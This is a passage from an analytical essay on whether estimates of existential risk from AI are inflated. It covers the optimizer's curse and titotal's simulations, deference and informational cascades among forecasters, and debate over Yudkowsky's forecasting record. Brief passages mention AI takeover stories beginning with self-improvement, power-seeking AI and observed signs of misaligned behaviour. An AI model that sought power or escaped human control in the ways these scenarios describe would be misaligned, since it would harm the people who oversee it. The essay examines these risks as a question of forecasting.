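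Ryan Greenblatt raised a different objection, noting that some people have immense financial incentives to stop concern about AI risk from becoming politically powerful. In 2024, titotal expected companies to start funding sceptics if regulation threatened their profits, as fossil fuel companies had done with climate change. But Greenblatt also suggested that careful rebuttals might not be the best strategy for people with these incentives, because rebuttals would draw attention to the risk. If so, more funding for sceptics wouldn't necessarily produce more good arguments for their side.

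### Sceptical work since 2025

In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, a 15,000-word essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but gradual, because people and institutions take time to adopt any technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they report that the essay became the most influential thing either had done, and that they decided to spend more time on the subject and write a book for publication in 2027. In October 2026, The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026) introduced the essay as "extremely influential".

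This is the sort of sustained work that Sempere and titotal found missing, but much of it concerns jobs and the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor treat safety as a largely separate matter. On safety, their main claim is that people can keep AI systems under control without first solving the problem of giving them the right goals, and that keeping control doesn't look particularly hard. If they are right, catastrophe is much less likely.

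In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI able to improve its own design would still run into limits outside the system. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended their framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improvement. He said he wasn't very worried about that possibility. The standard AI takeover story begins with self-improvement, so the framework is less reassuring about that story than about others. He and Kapoor also deny being AI sceptics.

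In the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider whether an AI that wants power would want it enough to destroy humanity. States seek power without destroying every rival, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere. Matthew Barnett, who lists his reasons for optimism in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, says he spends significant time countering arguments for AI risk.

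The gap has probably narrowed, but sceptical work still draws long rebuttals. Sempere worried that he would spend a few days on his post and the AI safety community would easily put weeks into arguing against it. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay has drawn rebuttals such as *AI is not normal technology* (2026), which opens by saying that its counterarguments could fill a book. Even so, a few more good sceptical arguments could matter a great deal. In the worked example, finding two more of the missing arguments against catastrophe would cut the community's estimate from 14% to about 4%.

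## Why the top-ranked risk may be overestimated

Even if a community recruited people at random and searched equally hard for arguments on both sides, it would probably overestimate the risk it ranks highest. Its estimates would still contain random errors, and the highest estimate is likely to be one that is too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same problem in decision analysis. Analysts who estimate the value of several options and choose the highest tend to be disappointed by the result.

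### How ranking favours overestimates

titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, gives an example with two threats. Threat A has a 0.25% chance of wiping out humanity and threat B has a 1% chance. An evaluator gets B nearly right, at 1.1%, but puts A at 2%. A now comes first, with an estimate eight times too high.

On average, evaluators overestimate the threat they rank highest. Suppose two threats each have a true probability of 0.1%, and each estimate is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. The higher estimate will be 1% unless both are too low, so the evaluator overestimates the top-ranked threat three times out of four. With ten such threats, it happens 99.9% of the time.

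*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains Smith and Winkler's general proof. Let *k* be the option with the highest estimate and *m* the option that is truly best, with true values μ and estimates *V*. Since *k* has the highest estimate, *V*ₖ ≥ *V*ₘ, and since *m* is the best, μₖ ≤ μₘ. Therefore μₖ − *V*ₖ ≤ μₘ − *V*ₘ. If the estimates are right on average, the right-hand side averages zero, so the left-hand side averages zero or less. The top-ranked option therefore falls short of its estimate on average, unless the evaluator is certain to pick the best option.

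The shortfall depends on how far apart the options really are. With three equally good options, the winner's estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, this falls to 0.54, and if they are three apart it almost vanishes. (The original paper gave 0.22 for the middle case. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced it after a consultant noticed a mistake in their simulation.)

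The more options are compared, the more the top-ranked one tends to be overestimated. The average overestimate is about 2 standard deviations for thirty equally good options and 2.5 for a hundred. An error of that size may be tolerable when the standard deviation is a few percent. But if estimates of existential risk are typically wrong by a factor of 100, an overestimate of 2.5 standard deviations is a factor of 100,000.

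### The standard correction

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what one would expect of such a risk before studying it. For existential risks it is easiest to do this in powers of ten. The correction needs a prior centre (the typical size of such risks), a spread τ of true risks around that centre, and a spread σ of the errors in the estimates. On the logarithmic scale,

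corrected value = prior centre + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (estimate − prior centre).

The fraction is the weight to give the estimate. Suppose the prior centre is 1 in 100,000, true risks typically lie within a factor of ten of it (τ = 1), and someone estimates a risk at 10%, which is four powers of ten above the centre. If σ is 2, the estimate's weight is 1/5, so the corrected value is only 0.8 powers of ten above the centre, or about 0.006%. If σ is 0.5, the weight is 4/5 and the corrected value is about 1.6%.

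| Typical error in the estimate | Weight | Corrected value (median) | Corrected value (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 (σ = 0.5) | 0.8 | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| Factor of 10 (σ = 1) | 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Factor of 100 (σ = 2) | 0.2 | 0.006% | 0.05% |

The averages are higher than the medians because the true risk is still uncertain after the correction, and the small chance that it is large raises the average a lot. The average is the right value of *p* to use when calculating the expected benefit of AI work. On Greaves and MacAskill's other assumptions, someone who counts only people now alive should prefer AI work to bednets if *p* is above about 0.3%. AI work is therefore far better than bednets in the top row and far worse in the bottom row, although both rows start from the same 10% estimate.

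The corrected median also depends on the prior's centre and on τ, the spread of true risks. With σ at 2, raising the centre to 1 in 1,000 raises the median from 0.006% to 0.25%. Doubling τ instead raises it to 0.1%, because an extreme estimate is more believable when true risks vary widely.

### Where the prior comes from

If the prior is right, the corrected estimates are neither too high nor too low on average, even for the top-ranked risk. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* adds a short proof that choosing by corrected estimates gives better results on average than choosing by raw ones. Neither guarantee holds if the prior is wrong.

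Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested a correction of this kind at Meta and found that it reduced bias more than existing methods did. A company that runs many experiments can learn from its records how widely true effects vary and how large its errors tend to be, but nobody has such records for human extinction.

Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI, called the Bayesian solution "straightforward" in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. A former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell disagreed in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, arguing that effective altruists rarely have the data to build a prior and that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". One of titotal's commenters made the related point that someone who has seen many global health programmes knows roughly how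 good a new one is likely to be, but it is unclear which set of cases an existential risk should be compared with.

These are good reasons to distrust any particular corrected figure, including those in the table, but weaker reasons to keep the original 10%. Leaving an estimate uncorrected gives it a weight of 1, which assumes that its error is negligible compared with the variation among true risks. That is also a claim about a prior, and it is unlikely to be true for a number that somebody largely guessed.

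According to titotal's *The best cause will disappoint you*, GiveWell multiplies its estimate for deworming programmes by 0.13 because the evidence that they raise incomes comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment. titotal looked for a similar discount in existential risk estimates, which rest on no trials, and found none. Forecasters may already lower their figures informally out of modesty, but it would be a coincidence if they lowered them by the right amount.

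### A hundred imaginary threats

titotal's 2026 simulation is an attempt to find out how large the curse might be for existential risks. It has four steps.

1. The computer draws 100 threats, each with a true probability of causing extinction. The probabilities follow a power law with exponent 2 and a floor of 1 in 10 million, so for every tenfold increase in danger, a tenth as many threats are at least that dangerous.
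2. It multiplies each true probability by a random error, which is equally likely to raise or lower it. The error has a standard deviation of two powers of ten, so about 68% of estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the truth. Any estimate above 100% becomes exactly 100%.
3. It ranks the threats by their estimates and compares the top estimate with that threat's true probability. In one run, the top threat had an estimate of 6.64% and a true probability of 0.00002%.
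4. It repeats all this several thousand times.

The median overestimate of the top-ranked threat was about 60,000 times, which titotal rounds to "50,000 times or more" in the summary. Typically, the threat looked like a 1-in-100 risk when the true risk was closer to 1 in a million. A hundred nearly equal threats would give about the same result, because the errors are so much larger than the differences between the true risks that the threat with the largest upward error usually ranks first.

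titotal chose a power law because earthquakes, war deaths, terrorist attacks and many other dangers roughly follow one. The argument is weak, as titotal admits, because those patterns compare large and small events of one type, such as big and small earthquakes, while the simulation compares different types of threat. The shape of the errors has a better justification. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that people often estimate these risks by multiplying several uncertain steps. Multiplying independent errors tends to produce a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which is what the simulation uses.

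titotal then varied the assumptions.

| Change to the simulation | Median overestimate of the top threat |
|---|---|
| None | about 60,000 times |
| 10 threats | about 1,000 times |
| 1,000 threats | about a million times |
| Typical error a factor of 10 instead of 100 | roughly a hundredth of the original |
| Exponent 1.5, and errors of 1.5 powers of ten | over 100 times |
| Evaluator underestimates every threat 1,000-fold on average | around ten times or more |

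Raising the exponent to 4 made little difference. titotal eliminated the overestimate only by combining ten threats, smaller errors, a strong optimistic bias and an exponent of 0.3, well below the 2 to 3 usual in nature. Changing all these assumptions in the opposite direction produced a trillion-fold overestimate. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly robust within this kind of model, but its size varies enormously with the assumptions.

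### Speculative threats beat well-studied ones

Estimates of some threats are much noisier than others. Astronomers can count asteroids, but there are no past AI takeovers to count. In another version of the simulation, titotal drew the true risks of 50 "grounded" and 50 "speculative" threats from the same distribution. The estimates were typically off by a factor of 10 for the grounded threats and 100 for the speculative ones.

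In the median case, the top-ranked speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top-ranked grounded one but was actually a quarter as dangerous. The ranking of grounded threats is somewhat informative, so the top one tends to be among the more dangerous, while picking the top-ranked speculative threat is closer to drawing one at random.

Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* put AI risk at 100 times nuclear risk, which is less than 175 times. Titotal therefore argues that someone who thought the AI figure much more uncertain could reasonably conclude that nuclear war is the greater danger, though titotal doesn't say Ord should.

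Ord estimates the risk at 10% for AI and 0.1% for nuclear war. With σ = 2 for AI, σ = 1 for nuclear war, and the same prior as before, the standard correction shrinks this hundredfold gap to roughly a tie. The corrected median is higher for nuclear war (0.01%, against 0.006% for AI), but the corrected average is slightly higher for AI (0.05%, against 0.04%).

### How much the parameters decide

In the most upvoted reply to titotal's post, dan.pandori thought the choice of parameters fully explained the result. The simulated true risks mostly fell within a factor of 100 of one another, while the estimates varied over about eight powers of ten. He considered the first range much too narrow and the second probably too wide.

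Another commenter, Jack_S, correctly objected that the simulation practically rules out very dangerous threats from the start. Under titotal's power law, the chance that a given threat has a true probability above 1% is 1 in 100,000, and the chance that any of the hundred does is about 1 in 1,000. An estimate of 10% in this simulation is almost certainly a mistake, but only because the power law makes large risks so rare.

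titotal answers that the floor of 1 in 10 million doesn't affect how many times too high the top estimate is. This is true until estimates start to hit 100%. If the floor were a thousand times higher and the errors stayed the same, the top estimate would usually be 100%, which doesn't resemble any ranking people have published. Errors of a factor of 100 therefore do require true risks to be small.

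But smaller errors and larger true risks could produce the same published figures. By a rough calculation, top estimates would also reach 10% or 20% if the true risks had a floor of 1 in 10,000 and estimates were typically off by a factor of 10. The true risk behind the top estimate would then usually be around 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in a million. These cases can't be distinguished from the estimates alone, so the size of the errors needs separate evidence.

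### How noisy are the estimates?

Forecasters' disagreement is the obvious evidence that AI risk may be overestimated. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Grilo (2024) measured this disagreement in the 2022 tournament. He converted 163 forecasts of AI extinction by 2100 into annual risks and set aside seven forecasts of exactly zero. The 95th percentile was 489,000 times the 5th, compared with 5,760 times for nuclear extinction.

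If these forecasts followed bell curves on a logarithmic scale, their standard deviations would be about 1.7 powers of ten for AI and 1.1 for nuclear war. These figures roughly support titotal's choice of 2 for speculative threats and 1 for grounded ones.

The AI forecasts are lopsided, though. The median is more than 10,000 times the 5th percentile, but the 95th percentile is only 46 times the median. Most of the disagreement is about whether a small risk is tiny or practically nonexistent, whereas the optimizer's curse comes from overestimates. The upper half alone has a spread of about one power of ten. In titotal's simulation, a spread of that size would reduce the overestimate to a factor of a few hundred.

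Disagreement among forecasters may be the wrong measure of error, since it doesn't reveal errors they all share. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a sample of college graduates for the probability that AI causes extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. When it showed people from the same sample examples of very unlikely events and asked them to fill in the blank in "1 in X", the median was 1 in 30 million. Tournament forecasters are more practised than these respondents, but if asking for percentages raises all their estimates, those estimates could agree closely and still be far too high.

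### Evidence, scrutiny and shared errors

The imaginary evaluator assesses each threat once and learns nothing more, whereas researchers have argued about AI for decades. Jack_S thinks that this scrutiny and many independent estimates greatly weaken the curse. He also cites recent evidence, including AI's observed cyber capabilities and signs of misaligned behaviour.

Averaging should help a lot if the errors are independent. The average of sixteen independent estimates, each with σ = 2, has σ = 0.5. If the estimates averaged 10% on the logarithmic scale, the corrected median in the earlier example would be 1.6% instead of 0.006%. But if a quarter of the variance comes from an error that everyone shares, averaging can't remove that part. However many people contribute estimates, σ never falls below 1 and the corrected median never rises above 0.1%.

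New evidence can reduce the noise even though nobody can observe the probability of extinction directly. Suppose a forecaster multiplies four steps, each uncertain by a factor of ten, which gives σ = 2. Settling one step reduces σ only slightly, but settling three reduces it to 1. If the estimate is still 10% afterwards, its corrected median rises from 0.006% to 0.1%. Evidence that AI systems can break into computer networks may settle one step in a takeover scenario but leave others, such as whether anyone could stop the systems, just as uncertain.

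titotal doubts that scrutiny has done enough. If the first estimate was 50,000 times too high and years of discussion removed a factor of 100, it would still be 500 times too high. Discussion has also produced little agreement, at least among the tournament's forecasters.

titotal does accept that correlated errors probably make the curse weaker than the simulation suggests. Someone who is too pessimistic about how governments respond to emergencies will overestimate AI, pandemics and nuclear war alike. All the figures will be too high, but the order will be right, because no threat has gained on the others. A forecaster who makes this mistake needs a lower estimate of every risk, not a special discount for the one at the top.

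Many people who give a figure for AI risk have never ranked a hundred threats, but the optimizer's curse can still affect their estimates, because they ask about AI only after somebody else has put it near the top of a list. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that escaping the curse requires choosing the top option with one set of estimates, then valuing it with a second set whose errors are independent of the first set's. A newcomer can provide that second estimate by working out the risk from scratch, but will probably repeat the error if they adopt the first evaluator's assumptions.

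titotal thinks this is what happened with AI. An early overestimate became common in one closely connected community, which passed it on to the rest of the field. The optimizer's curse would then have started the feedback loop without anyone being biased. Jack_S replies that several people identified AI as a danger before anyone ranked or quantified such risks, and that most later converts judged the arguments for themselves. Whether people such as Geoffrey Hinton really did so is a question about deference, and no simulation of random errors can answer it.

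### When the highest estimate is still the best choice

The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the optimizer isn't necessarily making bad decisions. The mistake is to expect too much from them. If every estimate is equally noisy and has the same prior, the correction shrinks each one toward the same centre by the same fraction, so their order doesn't change. The threat with the highest estimate still has the highest expected risk, even if its true risk is thousands of times lower than estimated and some other threat is probably worse. One of titotal's commenters, MaxReith, made this point about the original simulation.

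The inflated estimate can still mislead people who compare the top-ranked risk with something outside the ranking. Leaving it uncorrected may not affect a donor's choice between AI and pandemics, but it could lead the donor to wrongly favor AI over bednets.

When some estimates are noisier than others, the order can change as well. An earlier post by titotal gives an example with 30 charities whose true effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 50 lives for half of the charities and 200 for the speculative half. The charity with the highest estimate was speculative 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the highest estimate overall.

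The correction gives the well-studied charities a weight of 0.8 and the speculative ones 0.2, so with a prior centred on zero, a speculative charity must look four times as good as a well-studied one to rank equally. With these weights, the evaluator chose a well-studied charity 90% of the time and did better than with any of the simpler rules. But titotal had given both groups the same range of true effects. If the true effects of the speculative charities had also varied four times as much, both groups would have had the same weight, and the highest estimate would again have been the best choice. Someone who thinks AI could plausibly be either harmless or far more dangerous than any earlier technology can argue on the same grounds that estimates of its risk should be discounted less.

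The commenter simon pointed out that choosing a cause also depends on how much an extra dollar or hour achieves, not just on the size of the risk. A ranking by expected benefit therefore has a second source of noise, which is the guess about what fraction of the risk the work removes. But Jack_S argued that great uncertainty can be a reason to study a threat, because finding out whether it is real would redirect many other people's efforts.

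When estimates are equally noisy, each dollar still does the most expected good if spent on the top-ranked cause, despite the optimizer's curse. The curse alone therefore doesn't support some commenters' conclusion that funders should spread their money across several causes. MaxReith showed that spreading money becomes better if each additional person working on a threat achieves less than the one before.

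## Deference and counting the same opinion twice

If one influential person overestimates the danger of AI, the error can spread through deference to people who would not have made it themselves. Deferring means adopting someone's estimate, or moving toward it, because that person holds it. This is often sensible, but when people report the resulting estimate as their own view, one person's judgement can look like the judgement of many.

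### Impressions and all-things-considered views

MichaelA (2021), in *Independent impressions*, describes an independent impression as what someone would believe if they ignored the fact that other people disagree. It can still consider those people's reasons. An all-things-considered view also gives weight to what others believe and how trustworthy they seem. MichaelA bases decisions on his all-things-considered view but tries to keep track of both and make clear which one he is reporting.

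Suppose ten people discuss AI risk. From the arguments alone, nine would estimate the risk at 2%, and the tenth, whom the others admire, would estimate it at 40%. Their independent impressions average 5.8%. Each of the nine then moves halfway toward the admired colleague and reports 21%. A journalist who polls all ten will find an average of about 23% and much closer agreement than before. The admired colleague's opinion now has 55% of the weight in the average, up from 10%.

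Deference would have pulled the average down if the admired colleague had been a lone sceptic. Deference therefore supports the feedback charge only if people tend to defer to those with high estimates.

The two kinds of view are hard to keep apart. Emrik, a commenter on the EA Forum, points out that someone who hears "AI is *N* years away" along with some technical reasons may think the reasons changed their mind, when they just trusted the speaker. Their supposedly independent impression then includes the speaker's opinion.

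### How a cascade starts

Deference can hide most of what a group knows even when every member reasons perfectly. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) imagine people deciding one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be worthwhile or not. Each person gets a private hint, which is right with a probability *p* above one half, and sees everyone's earlier choices but not the earlier hints.

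The first person follows their own hint. The second person makes the same choice if their hint agrees with it, and tosses a coin if their hint conflicts, because the evidence is then evenly balanced. If both adopt, their choices outweigh any single hint, so the third person adopts even if their own hint is unfavourable. The fourth person can't learn anything about the third person's hint from this choice, so they are in the same position and also adopt, as does everyone after them.

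Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade. The chance that no cascade has started after ten people is below 0.1%. If each hint is right 70% of the time, their formula implies that the group will eventually settle on the wrong choice about a quarter of the time. A hundred people who pooled their hints and followed the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 tries.

Choosing a career is a lot like the choice in this model, because others can see that someone went to work on AI safety but not how strong that person's reasons were. A forecast reveals more. If someone would have said 20% but says 15% because of a private doubt, they pass on some of that doubt, although listeners can recover it only if they know how much of the number came from other people. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer, Tamuz and Welch note in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that learning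 from others can combine information efficiently as well as block it.

Cascades are also fragile because they rest on a few early hints, so a little new public evidence can reverse them. If people could see one another's hints, even those who followed the majority would add to the shared evidence, and enough contrary hints would eventually change everyone's choice. This is a good reason to publish independent impressions.

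### How many opinions are there?

In most groups, people base their estimates partly on their own thinking and partly on other people's estimates. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

That number is easy to find in a simple case. Suppose *n* forecasters make errors of the same typical size σ, and the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the forecasters' average is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. The average of *k* independent forecasters would have a variance of σ²/*k*. Setting the two equal gives

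*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Twenty forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.5 are therefore equivalent to 20/10.5, or about two, independent ones. Adding more forecasters with the same correlation ρ can never raise this number above 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case.

| Correlation between errors | 5 forecasters | 20 forecasters | 100 forecasters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | none |
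| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The relevant correlation, ρ, is between forecasters' errors rather than their opinions, since two forecasters may agree because both are right. Measuring ρ requires a record of questions with known answers, so nobody can measure it for AI catastrophe.

Forecasters can also share errors without deferring to anyone, for example by learning the subject from the same few books. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, argues for either training experts to keep their opinions relatively independent or combining those opinions with methods that account for dependence. Keeping opinions independent is hard in a young field where most newcomers take similar courses.

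### Whom people defer to about timelines

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (October 2022) suspected that few people who quoted AI timelines (forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive) had worked them out for themselves. Everything the community knew about timelines might come from "the same (e.g.) ten people". Members who didn't realise this would keep hearing the same views and conclude that the community had the question pretty well worked out.

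Evan Gaensbauer, who commented on the post, remembered more than a dozen people telling him in 2018 that AI would soon reach some threshold. Almost none of them could give a reason except that smart people they trusted were saying so. When he asked further, he traced the claim back to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Their opinions were effectively a single opinion, though Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later.

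Clarke launched a survey along with the post, asking people whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most about timelines, and 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong answered. The two most common answers, each at least twice as common as any other, were the respondent's own independent impression and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report on timelines at Open Philanthropy. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, each named roughly twice as often as anyone below these four, or more. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

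Clarke and a colleague thought some of the people named relied on similar assumptions or arguments, so they also grouped three of these five, Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky, into a single Open Philanthropy cluster.

The survey gives only rough support to Clarke's suspicion that a few people have a lot of influence, because anyone could take part and the questions didn't ask how much weight respondents gave each person. Respondents may also have exaggerated their independence, because the community admires people who have their own view. One reader of the results admitted that even when they thought they had their own view, Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had largely shaped it.

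This deference doesn't clearly push forecasts in one direction. The same reader remembered Cotra's dates as 2040 or 2050, while Kokotajlo expected advanced AI within five to seven years. The survey also didn't cover the risk of catastrophe, and people may defer to someone else on that.

### Garfinkel on Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky did more than almost anyone to develop the case for worrying about AI. In his 2022 essay "Death with Dignity", he implied that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. The essay alarmed many readers, although it contained few new arguments.

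The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel responded in June of that year with *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*. He argued that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky about AI risk more than to anyone else who is smart and has spent a lot of time on the subject. He cited a series of Yudkowsky's earlier predictions as evidence.

Garfinkel considered two of Yudkowsky's forecasts fairly clear failures. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he apparently believed that his own small team could build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

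Three other examples were more disputable. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky expected a small team with little computing power to discover a deep insight and build an AI that would improve itself and abruptly transform the world. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data, which both turned out to be central to AI progress. By the early 2010s, Yudkowsky put the chance of catastrophe at around 50%, based on arguments that Garfinkel thinks had important gaps. Later in the decade, Yudkowsky relied on coherence arguments, which use theorems about rational choice to predict how advanced AI will behave. Garfinkel agrees with critics who say these theorems imply little or nothing about advanced AI's behavior.

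Garfinkel's last example was that, as far as he knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account. He concluded that Yudkowsky's record was mixed at best and that Yudkowsky tended to express dramatic views with too much confidence. Garfinkel's own estimate of existential risk from misaligned AI this century was in the low-to-mid single digits of percent, which he still called extremely high.

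Cherry-picking is an obvious objection, and Garfinkel used the word himself. Predictions chosen because they look bad can't show how often someone is right. Garfinkel later explained that he had picked the first examples that came to mind of the beliefs guiding Yudkowsky's work at each stage, then realised they might well be a biased sample. He conceded that the post did too little to support its central claim about deference, and said he might drop the coherence example.

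Some commenters also doubted that the early predictions were relevant, and one compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly high school essay. Garfinkel answered that few people of that age start an organisation and spend years fighting something they expect to kill everyone within a decade. The old forecast is also relevant because it closely resembles the current one, but it is only one forecast, made more than twenty years earlier.

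The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought Garfinkel was using the wrong standard. He argued that making big claims early in a new field leads to a mixed record, and that people with cleaner records have often made no big claims at all. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously. He thought the EA community's large shift towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade was much stronger evidence in Yudkowsky's favour.

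This last point assumes that members changed their views because of the arguments or the evidence. If they were deferring to Yudkowsky, Ngo is counting Yudkowsky's opinion a second time, as evidence that Yudkowsky is right. Garfinkel suspected that such deference played an important part, sometimes through chains of people who defer to one another.

But Ngo also saw a danger in choosing whom to trust by how sensible their numbers sound. This practice rewards people who report all-things-considered views over those who report their own impressions, so "people are deferring to people who are deferring to people". Among the ten colleagues, a listener who preferred moderate-sounding forecasters would choose one of the nine who say 21%, without learning that this person's own impression was 2%.

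### When the exact number matters

Ngo thought that few decisions depend on whether someone's probabilities are twice as high as they should be. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, disagreed, arguing that preventing a pandemic from causing extinction does lasting good only if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway. A 99.99% chance that AI kills everyone reduces the value of that work by a factor of 10,000, while a chance below 50% reduces it by less than half. Shah had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky's estimate was 99.99%. Ngo guessed that it was closer to 95%, which would still reduce the value by a factor of 20.

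Ngo replied that nobody should adopt one person's probabilities question by question. He would give each worldview a share of the available resources and spend that share on whatever is most important according to that worldview. Yudkowsky's worldview would then influence AI research without taking all the money from work on pandemics. But Shah pointed out that the size of the shares still matters a great deal, because raising one worldview's share from 10% to 20% doubles the money and staff devoted to its priorities.

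### Deferring at a discount

A person can also defer to experts while allowing for the possibility that they exaggerate. In a comment on Nuño Sempere's 2023 post on AI risk, a reader who worked at 80,000 Hours described "deferring at a discount" to people who know a lot about AI and have high estimates. The reader found their arguments persuasive but arrived at a somewhat lower probability, then lowered it further, to about 5%, because of worries like Sempere's.

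Another reader asked why the forecast was 1 in 20 and not 1 in 1,000. The factors behind it are uncertain by many orders of magnitude, so one would expect people's estimates to vary just as widely. Yet this reader hardly ever saw anyone say 0.1% or 0.001%, and suspected that people said 5% to mean "can't rule it out".

A better defence of 5% is that it averages two views. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the worried specialists are right to say 50%, and that otherwise the risk is 1 in 100,000. Their overall estimate would be about 5%. To get down to 0.1%, they would have to put the chance that the specialists are right at only 0.2%, which seems far too dismissive of people who have studied the subject for years.

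But this calculation assumes that one of the two figures is correct. If both are noisy measurements of the same risk, averaging them on a logarithmic scale makes more sense. The same weights then give 0.003%, less than a thousandth of the original result. A discount also doesn't remove double counting. Someone who gives the specialists more weight because there are a hundred of them may still be deferring to only two independent opinions.

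The first reader pointed out that this habit of discounting worried people's probabilities could tempt them to state ever higher ones, so that the discounted figures end up closer to what they believe. Another commenter accepted that the incentive could exist but saw no sign of it in practice.

### In-house sources and peer review

David Thorstad objects that high estimates of existential risk often rest on reports and posts from within the community that never went through ordinary peer review. Cotra, for example, worked for the movement's main funder and circulated her report as a draft instead of publishing it in a journal, yet Clarke's respondents deferred to her more than to anyone except themselves.

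Outside review is valuable because outsiders are less likely to make the same errors as the author. Colleagues can find a mistake in the arithmetic, but they will probably miss an assumption that everyone they know shares. If later authors cite the report and one another, readers may also mistake several works with a common origin for independent evidence.

Journal referees can't check the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe against data either, and they have blind spots too. Forum posts often attract faster and more public criticism than academic papers. For example, commenters persuaded Garfinkel to reconsider his treatment of coherence arguments. The lack of peer review is therefore a reason to look for outside criticism of a figure, but not to assume that the figure is too high.

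### Is deference really the problem?

Most people routinely defer to experts. Michael Plant, commenting on *Independent impressions*, said that if his doctor prescribed something for a minor ailment, it wouldn't be worth his time to check the reasoning. Garfinkel likewise thinks newcomers to AI risk should give some weight to people who have studied it for years. But forecasters of AI catastrophe lack the track record that supports a doctor's authority.

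A better reply is that the community disagrees publicly. Garfinkel's estimate was in the single digits, while Yudkowsky thought catastrophe was nearly certain, and researchers' estimates in Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey ranged from about 2% to 98%. People who copied a leader would not disagree this much, so a complete cascade is unlikely.

The forecasters could still share a large error, which their disagreement wouldn't reveal. Suppose each forecaster's error has a standard deviation of two powers of ten, and errors correlate at 0.5. Half of the variance then comes from an error they all share, and the rest from their individual errors. The individual errors would scatter their estimates around the group's centre by a typical factor of 26, but the shared error could easily make the whole group too high or too low by the same factor.

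It would help more if people outside the community reached similar conclusions on their own. In the formula, adding nineteen members to a group that starts with one raises its worth from 1 to 1.9 when their errors correlate at 0.5. Adding a single outsider whose errors are independent then raises it from 1.9 to 2.9, slightly more than the nineteen members added, provided the group's average and the outsider's estimate are weighted correctly.

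Defenders of high estimates often cite Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped create deep learning and built their careers long before EA existed. When Hinton left Google in 2023, he said he no longer thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. One reason he gave was that copies of a digital system can share what they learn far more efficiently than people can. Bengio has said that the abilities of ChatGPT shook him and that he then began reading more about AI safety.

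Both men became more worried about the pace of progress because of what they saw in their own field, so their views on that point are nearly independent evidence. Their views on whether advanced AI would escape human control are less independent. Both argue that an AI with almost any goal could benefit from gaining power, but AI safety researchers had been saying this for years, and Bengio says he turned to their field. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had worked out the argument on their own, though it is still some evidence, because two experts who had every opportunity to find a flaw in the argument evidently didn't.

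Counting only the scientists who became worried would also bring back a selection effect. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens human existence. He comes from the same research tradition and had access to much the same technical evidence, so anyone who counts Hinton and Bengio as independent experts should count him too.

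## Motivated reasoning, incentives and the cost of dissent

Someone who has read all the arguments and defers to nobody can still misjudge the risk of an AI catastrophe because one answer would suit them better. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviewed the research and defined a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning.

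### How a wish can change an estimate

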